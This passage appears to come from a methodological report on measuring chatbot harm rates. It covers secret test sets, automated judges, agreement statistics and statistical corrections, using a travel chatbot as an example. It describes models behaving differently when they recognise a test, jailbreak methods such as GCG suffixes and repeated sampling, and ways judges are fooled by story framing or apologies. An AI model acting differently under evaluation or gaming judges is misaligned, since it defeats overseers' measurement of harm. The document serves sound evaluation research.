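The setup also did not fully guarantee that the prompts stayed secret from Google. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to remove, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The computer was in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched the published code. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though much less than if it had sent the prompts in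 plain text. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in inspection and verification and plan to work on them.

The method will also have to work on larger systems, because the test ran on a single graphics processor and the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost. That time could matter a great deal to a company that wants to rerun a test after every change.

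### What secrecy costs

Keeping test prompts secret prevents outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 "harmful" prompts in a well-known study were fairly innocent, which they could discover only because the prompts were public. If the prompts had been secret, the study's high success rates would have gone unchallenged.

Publishing some of the test prompts helps outsiders judge the quality of the hidden ones. If reviewers find that 5% of AILuminate's practice prompts make no sense, they can reasonably suspect that about 5% of the hidden prompts make no sense either, provided that both came from the same pool. An organisation can also publish its definitions and let an independent reader examine the hidden prompts under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust that reader.

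Secrecy can also make it harder for developers to fix problems. In the pilot, Google DeepMind could not see the responses, so it could not learn from individual failures or argue that a judge had made a mistake. A developer that receives only a poor score knows that something is wrong but not what it is. Google partly addresses this problem in its assurance evaluations by sharing general findings, but each finding also reveals something about the test.

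Every published score also reveals a little about the test. If the travel company could submit a new version of its chatbot to a secret test each week, after 20 weeks it could pick the version with the lowest harm rate, just as it did with its own prompts. The organisers can limit the number of attempts or report results less precisely. AILuminate gives ratings from low to high risk, and a broad rating is harder to tune against than a percentage because most small changes to a system don't affect it. Buyers also learn less from it about how two similar systems differ.

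A test set goes out of date even if its prompts stay secret. The travel company's prompts may come to sound old-fashioned, or the chatbot may gain a feature that no prompt covers. Google warns that very capable models can score close to 99% on public benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress. Scores on a private test can also get this high. The owners then have to write new prompts, which costs money and makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

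Running a secret test can also expose it, because testing a model through its maker's service sends the prompts to that company. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, worked with a US government centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company held the data out. Scale has already tested about 30 models, and if it used the makers' ordinary services, those companies could have recorded the questions.

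Keeping prompts secret also doesn't help measure harms that the prompts don't cover. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 uses single prompts and excludes hazards that need longer or repeated interaction, such as bias.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test, even if it has never seen that prompt before. Test prompts often have features that real messages lack, such as unusual tidiness, a bluntly stated harmful request, or a company that obviously doesn't exist. Training data contains many descriptions of safety tests, so a model can learn to associate those features with cautious answers. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models have become more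 capable since then, so testers should not assume that the model they are testing will fail to recognize a test.

Keeping prompts secret will not prevent a model from responding differently to prompts that look like tests, which is a separate problem from contamination. Suppose the travel chatbot gives a demeaning reply to 10% of provocative prompts that look like ordinary messages, but to only 4% of those that look like tests. If half of the company's 200 prompts look like tests, the measured harm rate would be 7%, while customers who write similar things in their own words would get demeaning replies 10% of the time. The test could also overstate harm if a model treated an obviously artificial request as a harmless exercise and answered it more freely.

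Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's answers, so testers need to look for a change in behaviour. The travel company could write each request twice, once as a neat test prompt and once in the style of a real customer, with typing errors and irrelevant details about the holiday. If the harm rates clearly differed, the company would know that the style of its prompts affects the result. It could not be sure that recognition was the cause, since typing errors may affect the replies in other ways.

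Using real customers' messages, with their permission and without their names, would make the test harder to recognise. Some signs of testing would probably remain, particularly in tests of systems that can use other software, where testers have to build a convincing imitation of an office or a bank. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings where testers obtained them.

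## Scoring responses by machine

The travel company's harm rate depends on the judge that scores the responses, however well the company guards its 200 prompts. Testers use three main kinds of judge, and each one checks for something slightly different from harm.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches for words. In tests of jailbreaks it usually looks for signs of refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested one such list of 37 phrases from an earlier study. The list includes "never", which the program matches even inside other words, so instructions for breaking into a house would count as a refusal if they contained "whenever". A harmless joke would count as a successful attack if it contained none of the phrases. This method takes little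 computation and always gives the same result for the same text, but it measures only whether certain phrases are absent.

The second kind is a trained classifier, a model trained on examples that people or other models labelled as harmful or harmless. What it counts as harmful depends on how those examples were labelled. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses both the request and the response to classify text as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier, from the benchmark of the same name, checks whether the response is a clear instance of the behaviour the attacker asked for. OpenAI Moderation checks only the response, against a fixed list of categories that does not include misinformation. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language. It flagged three of 1,040 responses but none of the 48 that a person had labelled harmful, most of which gave harmful instructions in polite language.

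The third kind is a language model that follows written instructions, called a rubric. One published rubric is little more than a request to rate a text's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and it does not show the model what the user asked for. Another sets out rules, for example that a response that only discusses the harmful behaviour does not count. The main attraction of this method is that the travel company could put its own definition of demeaning text into a rubric without training a model.

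However, the language model may not apply the definition it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges differing definitions of safety and new information about the context. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with what they had already learned about safety. A judge that has learned to treat compliments as harmless might therefore pass a patronising one, even if the company's rubric includes a rule to flag it. The company could check this by scoring a few such compliments with and without that rule. If the verdicts were the same, the rule would be having no effect.

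### Eight judges on the same responses

Researchers often let the scoring model define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, 23 borrowed one from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 relied on whatever the scoring model counted as harmful. Some papers did more than one of these. The review covered papers that used the term "red teaming", so it may have missed company reports and studies of jailbreaks under other names.

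They then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, and applied two attacks to two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first attack, GCG, adds a string of characters that a program has tuned to make the model comply. The second alters the model's internal calculations to suppress its refusals. Eight judges scored all 2,080 responses, and the first author labelled the 1,040 from the GCG attack by hand, without seeing the judges' scores.

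The table shows the results for those 1,040 responses, of which the author labelled 48 harmful and 992 harmless. Kappa, explained below, measures agreement.

| Judge | Llama-2 harm rate | Llama-3 harm rate | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-word matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
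| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

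The rates of harmful responses range from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier labeled Llama-2's responses harmful more than twice as often as Llama-3's, while OpenAI Moderation flagged Llama-3's more often. The human annotator found little difference between the models. Only the difference measured by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

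The two judges made errors for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama-3's harmless responses. Word matching identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons, so the mention of a bomb seems to have triggered the flags.

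Flagging a refusal is a mistake under any sensible definition of harm, but some disagreements between scorers arise because their definitions differ. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody. Either verdict is defensible unless the definition of harm specifies whether obvious jokes count.

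The measured rate of harm also depends on the threshold for counting a response as harmful. With the same scores from the 1-to-5 judge, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some studies do, gave 1.3%. The 0-to-10 judge's rate hardly changed with the threshold, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

When the true difference was large, the choice of judge mattered much less. All eight judges gave the second attack a higher success rate than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A researcher could have used any of them to tell which attack was stronger, but the choice of judge could decide which of two similar models looked safer.

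These figures don't show how well today's judges perform. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and all the prompts were in English. One person labeled the responses using one written criterion. Like the rules given to the highest-scoring judge, that criterion didn't count responses that merely discussed the request, which may partly explain why that judge agreed so well with the human labels. Newer judges will also disagree if their developers define harm differently.

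### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human annotator on 92.3% of the responses, which sounds good until one looks at the counts:

| | Annotator: harmful | Annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 13 | 45 |
| Judge passed it | 35 | 947 |

The judge caught only 13 of the 48 harmful responses, and most of its 58 flags were wrong. Its agreement with the annotator is high because nearly all the responses were harmless and it passed most of those. A judge that never flagged anything would have missed every harmful response and still agreed with the annotator on 992 of the 1,040 responses, or 95.4%.

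Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It works like the Fleiss's kappa that Anthropic's researchers used for several reviewers, but for two raters. The annotator labelled 4.6% of the responses harmful and the judge flagged 5.6%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, both would have chosen "harmful" for about 0.3% of the responses and "harmless" for about 90.1%:

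chance agreement = (0.046 × 0.056) + (0.954 × 0.944) ≈ 0.903

kappa = (0.923 − 0.903) ÷ (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21

The judge that never flags anything scores exactly 0, no better than chance, despite its 95.4% agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.85 if half the responses in a sample are harmful, but about 0.61 if only 5% are. Developers should report the true and false positive rates alongside kappa. For OpenAI Moderation, these rates were 27% and 4.5%.

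Raw and chance-corrected agreement also differ when judges are compared with each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models assess GPT-4o-mini's answers to two groups of requests. For violence and other obvious harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time on whether the English answers were safe, and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, was 0.60. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions such as hiring, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Five of the judges passed most of these answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 classed most of them as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

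Easy cases can make a judge look better than it is. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight judges passed the same 918 responses and flagged the same 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrates on harder cases like these. It attacked four models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had already flagged. The people considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. It then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and they were right only slightly more than half the time.

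Judges got nearly half of this sample wrong, but their error rate across all responses is probably lower. The sample left out everything the first judge had passed, which was mostly plain refusals that any judge would probably get right. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack, which matters when comparing models. When attackers sent the harmful requests unaltered, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B correctly and up to 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

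A majority vote of several judges does not necessarily help. For some of the harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the people. When the other judges were all wrong about a response, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

### Changes of style and language

A good judge should give the same verdict when the wording of a response changes but its meaning does not. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 responses, half of them harmful, which a language model rewrote as bulleted lists, news reports and stories. Human labels stayed almost exactly the same, but the story style misled three of the four judges. The share of harmful responses missed by the HarmBench classifier rose from 12% to 36%, which is 12 more misses among only 50 harmful responses. WildGuard's share rose from 2% to 12%. Bulleted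 lists made little difference. The paper also found that text added deliberately to mislead a judge could be much more effective than a change of style.

An apology can have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apology in front of a response and left the rest unchanged, so that the model appeared to decline and then complied anyway. They asked 11 judges which version was safer, with ties allowed. Most chose the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Lengthening responses without changing their meaning changed win rates by less than 2.5 points.

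Close agreement with people did not guarantee that a judge ignored the apology. If most of the safe responses in a labelled sample begin with "I'm sorry", a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies, but it will then mark a response as safe when an apology is followed by something harmful. These judges are now old, but the same weakness appeared in tests that government AI safety institutes ran in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges and people disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model explained how and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail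 seemed to encourage the test.

The judge in that exercise was much less reliable in some languages than in others. Its verdicts differed from human annotators' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Most languages had only a few annotators, so some of the variation may come from differences between annotators.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated each answer to keep its content constant across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed one answer as safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked warnings, although the English version lacked them too. They also reworded the English advice in ten ways, and Gemini's safety verdicts on versions of the same answer matched only 78% of the time. Some rewordings made the advice sound more or less confident, which might reasonably change a verdict, but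 translation shouldn't change it. They had no human labels, so their results show that the verdicts were inconsistent but not which ones were wrong.

Researchers do not always check for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes studies that never compared the judge's scores with human scores, relied on agreement figures from English, or reported a single figure for all their languages combined.

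### Judges that score their own model

Language models also tend to be lenient towards their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains any commas or whether code passes a test. It compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. In the coding tests, most of the 12 judges were more lenient towards their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, but it judged 97% of all the tests correctly. On instruction-following, the difference was statistically clear for only two judges.

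When the criteria were more subjective, as in a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalise a fault were more vulnerable to this bias than those that reward a merit, which is a concern for harm tests because almost all their criteria penalise faults. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

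Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers. The judges seem to favour answers like their own, even when the names are hidden.

There is less evidence about harm tests. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as mental health counsellors, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to rescore replies that GPT-4o-mini had judged. The two judges agreed on about 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, and the paper concluded that neither judge favoured its own family of models. But an agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient, and two judges that agree only 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question can't both be reliable.

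The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than any system being tested. This is not always possible in a large comparison, and Thomson Reuters used one of its five tested models as the judge. Evaluators in that position can rescore a sample of responses with an unrelated judge and check whether the model that served as the first judge scores lower relative to the others.

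### When annotators disagree

All these comparisons treat people's labels as correct, but people also disagree with each other. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, reviewers' agreement on a yes-or-no verdict never rose above 0.55 on Fleiss's kappa. Vij and colleagues found that annotators sometimes changed their own verdict when they saw the same prompt again.

Annotators' knowledge also affects their labels. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether a piece of malicious code would work, but may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history is false. The right answer can also depend on the annotator's country. One prompt in the safety institutes' tests involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that assessed the Cantonese responses noted that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so for them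 the prompt no longer tested a violation.

Disagreement between annotators limits how closely any judge can match them. Suppose two annotators label the travel company's responses and agree on 90% of them. On the other 10%, a judge can match only one of the two, so its average agreement with them cannot exceed 95%. A judge that appears to exceed that limit has probably been compared with only one annotator and has learned to reproduce that person's labels.

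Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes that clearer guidelines would prevent. Others reflect different values, and training annotators further will not settle whether a mild joke about forgetful pensioners is demeaning. If the company takes a majority vote among three annotators and only the one over 75 objects to the joke, it discards the opinion of the person the joke is about. It would be better to record the split and decide openly whose judgement the test should follow.

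### How to validate a judge

Validation starts with a written criterion. Wan and colleagues recommend stating whether a response counts as harmful because it does what the attacker asked or because it could cause harm. They used different tests for different requests. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do damage. The annotator wrote this criterion after labelling 520 pilot responses, then kept it unchanged and excluded the pilot responses from the results. The travel company should also revise its rubric on one set of labelled responses and measure agreement on another, for the same reason that it holds out its test prompts.

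Next, people label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label each response, so that the company can check whether the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. The sample must include enough harmful responses to estimate the judge's true positive rate precisely. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 10 of the company's 16 demeaning responses, or 63%, but with so few cases its true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 82%.

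Labelling thousands of random responses would narrow that range, but most of the effort would go on harmless text. A more efficient method is to run two different judges and label every response on which they disagree, plus a random sample of those both flagged and another of those both passed. Without the last sample, there would be no way to count the harmful responses that both judges missed. The company then has to weight the groups by their real sizes to estimate the error rates, which it can also use to correct the harm rate, as the next section explains.

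The company should calculate agreement separately for each category of harm, each language and each system under test. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, bilingual reviewers checked a 5% sample that covered every language and category, and got a kappa of about 0.64. The sample was sensibly designed, but one overall figure could hide a language in which the judge does badly. Separate figures for each system are especially important when comparing two chatbots, because a judge that misses more of one chatbot's harmful responses will make that chatbot look safer. The company can also rewrite some labelled responses in another style, or add an apology, to see whether the judge's verdicts change.

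Finally, the company has to repeat the check whenever the judge's model, rubric or threshold changes. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared answers that models gave in English with answers in the language of a web page they had read. With GPT-4o as the judge, the harm rate was 50.3% for English and 57.4% for the page's language, an increase of 7.1 points. GPT-5.5 agreed with GPT-4o on 93.3% of the same answers (a kappa of 0.87), but its rates were 48.7% and 54.1%, an increase of 5.4 points. Scoring the English answers with GPT-4o and the others with GPT-5.5 would have shown an increase of only 3.8 points. A company that changes its judge should therefore keep its old responses and score them again with the new judge.

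## When two harm rates can be compared

Suppose the travel company's chatbot has a harm rate of 7% and a rival's has 4%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such rates can show which system is safer only if they meet two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid estimate of its own quantity. Using the same judge for both systems is not enough to make their rates comparable.

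### The analogy with a medical trial

To explain these conditions, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or the standard one. Three years later, 65% of patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, and for them the figures are only estimates of each treatment's survival rate in a much larger population.

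If the researchers had counted survivors after two years for one treatment and three years for the other, the comparison would be meaningless no matter how many patients took part. Even a fair comparison of survival would not show which treatment is better, because it leaves out side effects and cost.

A harm rate is likewise an estimate of how a system would respond to a much larger set of prompts. If the travel company counts harmful responses and its rival counts conversations that contain at least one, their rates can't be compared directly, just as the researchers' two-year and three-year figures can't be. Harm tests have the further problem that raters can disagree about whether a response is harmful, while doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died.

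Comparing two systems on the same test can be unfair if one of them may have trained on the prompts. A fair comparison can also use different prompts for different settings. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic language in Canada, where a test needs different prompts in English and French but a single definition of toxicity.

Rates for different harms are especially hard to compare. One model in Microsoft's 2023 comparison leaked songs in 45.8% of its tests and produced violent content in 17.7%, but the song prompts may have been more effective at eliciting the harm they tested for. The rates would be comparable if both sets of prompts were random samples of what users ask, because they would then reflect how often users get each kind of harmful response.

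### How the counting rule changes the rate

Suppose a prompt draws a harmful response 1% of the time. Someone who sends it once will probably see nothing wrong, but someone who sends it 392 times will almost certainly get at least one harmful response:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an existing one on Meta's Llama 2 13B. They reported success rates of 0.89 for theirs and 0.31 for the existing one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study had counted successes differently for the two methods. For the new jailbreak, it generated 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to select the most promising one, and judged only that one. For the existing jailbreak, it generated and judged a single response to each prompt. The new jailbreak may still be better, but we can't tell from these two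 rates. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of attempts at each prompt.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 100 of the study's prompts. They tried 49 settings of the model and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each setting. About 20% of individual responses counted as successes at most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random.

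These results are compatible because an average does not show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose that 14 of the travel company's 200 prompts always draw a demeaning response and the other 186 never do. The harm rate is 7% on a single run, and after ten runs the share of prompts that have failed at least once is still 7%. Suppose instead that every prompt has a 7% chance of failing each time. A single run still gives about 7%, but after ten runs about 52% of the prompts will have failed at least once.

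Repetition alone can therefore produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, without modifying them. They collected 50 responses to each prompt at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks Chu and colleagues compared had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. An audit had also found many of the prompts fairly harmless. Even so, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts the best of many attempts should first show that it beats plain repetition.

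Researchers also count successes differently. If three wordings of an attack each work on a different 20 of 100 requests, the best single wording has a success rate of 20%, but the rate is 60% if a request counts as a success when any of the three works. Researchers have called both calculations "Top-1". Some also tune an attack on the same prompts they use to score it, which makes the attack look more effective than it is, much as choosing the best of 20 rewordings made the travel company's chatbot look better than it was.

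The right counting rule depends on what the company wants to know. Most customers ask a question once, so the rate for single responses better reflects their experience. A determined attacker can keep trying, so a rate that accounts for repeated attempts is more relevant to that risk. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often describe their rule ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. If the company saves the verdict on every response, it can recalculate the rate under another rule later.

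### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Two rates that follow the same counting rule can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Call the true harm rate *a*. The judge flags some of the harmful responses, at its true positive rate (TPR), and some of the harmless ones, at its false positive rate (FPR). The harm rate that the test will show, on average, is the sum of the two:

expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

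Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Systems A and B both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet A scores 0.46 on average and B scores 0.60. Only one pair of error rates for each system fits those figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
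| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference in errors.

Real judges have different error rates on different systems, as the HarmBench classifier did on Llama-2 and Llama-3. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of judge changed which of two Anthropic models had the higher success rate. With one judge, the rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the other, they were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

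If the judge's error rates are the same on both systems, the difference between the two expected rates is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). As long as the judge is better than guessing, the safer system will still score better on average, but the difference will look smaller than it is.

### Correcting for the judge

Solving the equation for *a* gives a way to correct the rate:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

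This is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is most important when a harm is rare. Suppose 4% of the chatbot's responses are demeaning, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 responses, the expected counts are:

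| | Demeaning | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Passed | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is 8.4%, more than twice the true rate, and 57% of the flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.04. Without it, the company would also underestimate its progress. If a new version halved the true rate to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 8.4% to 6.7%, and even a true rate of zero would produce a reported rate of 5%.

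Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true harm rate at which a judge's bias changes direction. For this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. Magooda and colleagues' advice to treat a measured harm rate as a lower bound would therefore be wrong for this judge unless the harm were very common, though it would be right for a judge that almost never raised a false alarm.

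To use the correction, the company needs a sample of responses that people have labelled, so that it can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. The judge must also be better than guessing, so its TPR must exceed its FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the two are close. OpenAI Moderation, one of the eight judges compared earlier, had a TPR of 27% and an FPR of 4.5%. Because the correction divides by the difference between them, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would become an error of more than four points in the corrected rate.

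The labelled sample must represent the judge's mistakes on the system under test. Applying error rates averaged over several chatbots to each of them can make a comparison less accurate. For systems A and B, the average TPR is 0.83 and the average FPR is 0.23, which give corrected harm rates of 0.38 and 0.62. The systems are equally safe, but this correction widens the apparent difference between them from 14 percentage points to 23.

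The correction also adds uncertainty, because the TPR and FPR are estimates. Suppose people have labelled 100 demeaning and 200 harmless responses, and the judge then flags 84 of 1,000 new ones. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 7.7% for the true rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless responses, on which the judge made only about ten mistakes. With 2,000 harmless responses, the interval would be 1.8% to 6.5%. When a harm is rare, labelling more harmless responses can therefore improve the corrected rate more than labelling more harmful ones.

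At that point the company might do better without the judge. If people labelled 2,000 randomly chosen responses and found 4% of them demeaning, the interval from those labels alone would be about 3.1% to 4.9%. The correction is more useful when the company can label responses once and reuse the judge's error rates for many later runs, as long as it occasionally checks that those rates haven't changed.

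Other methods combine the human labels and the judge's verdicts in a single estimate, which can be more precise. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because the alternatives can become biased when the labelled responses differ from the test responses, for instance when a larger share of the labelled responses are harmful. The older formula works despite that difference as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both sets of responses.

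### How many cases a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and reporting the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary from sample to sample. For a proportion *p* of *n* independent cases, it is:

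standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result.

This formula doesn't work when a system passes every case, because it gives a standard error of zero. Instead, we can find the highest true rate at which the system would still have at least a 5% chance of passing every case. For 1,000 independent cases, that rate is about 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. This is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. For any large number of cases, the bound is roughly three divided by that number.

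The judge affects this bound too. If it catches only 27% of harmful responses, a true rate of about 1.1% could still produce no flags in 1,000 cases. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Feng and colleagues have worked out how to calibrate an imperfect judge when a developer wants to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

The upper bound depends on the cases being independent. If the 1,000 cases consist of 50 templates with 20 variants each, and the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the company effectively has only 50 cases, and the upper bound is nearly 6%. Most sets fall between these extremes. Miller found that on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which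 found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

Detecting small differences between systems takes large tests. In Microsoft's comparison, the models' rates for violent content ranged from 17.1% to 17.7%. If each model were tested on a separate set of prompts, an observed difference of 0.6 percentage points would need about 31,000 cases per model to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If 0.6 points were the true difference, a test of that size would still miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 63,000 cases per model.

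Giving both systems the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are more provocative than others, and when two systems get different sets, one may get more of the provocative ones by chance. With a shared set, both systems get the same provocative prompts, and the analyst can compare their results prompt by prompt. If the correlation between the two systems' results were 0.5, this paired test would need only about half as many prompts as a test with separate sets.

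The travel company's rate fell from 14 failures in 200 to six after it changed the chatbot's instructions. If those had been two separate sets of 200 prompts, the difference would not be statistically significant. But the prompts were the same, so the company can look at just those whose results changed. If all six remaining failures were among the original 14, eight prompts improved and none got worse. If the new instructions had no real effect, improvements and deteriorations would be equally likely, and the chance that all eight would go the same way would be less than 1%. If the six failures were all on prompts that the old version had passed, 14 improved and six got worse, which could easily happen by chance. The harm rates are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the rates leaves out how many prompts improved and how many got worse.

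The company can also send each prompt several times and average the results. This reduces the variation from the chatbot's random choice of words, but not the variation from the choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four responses per question halves the variance, and no number of responses could reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against turning down the chatbot's randomness to get steadier results, because the company would then be testing a chatbot that behaves differently from the one customers use.

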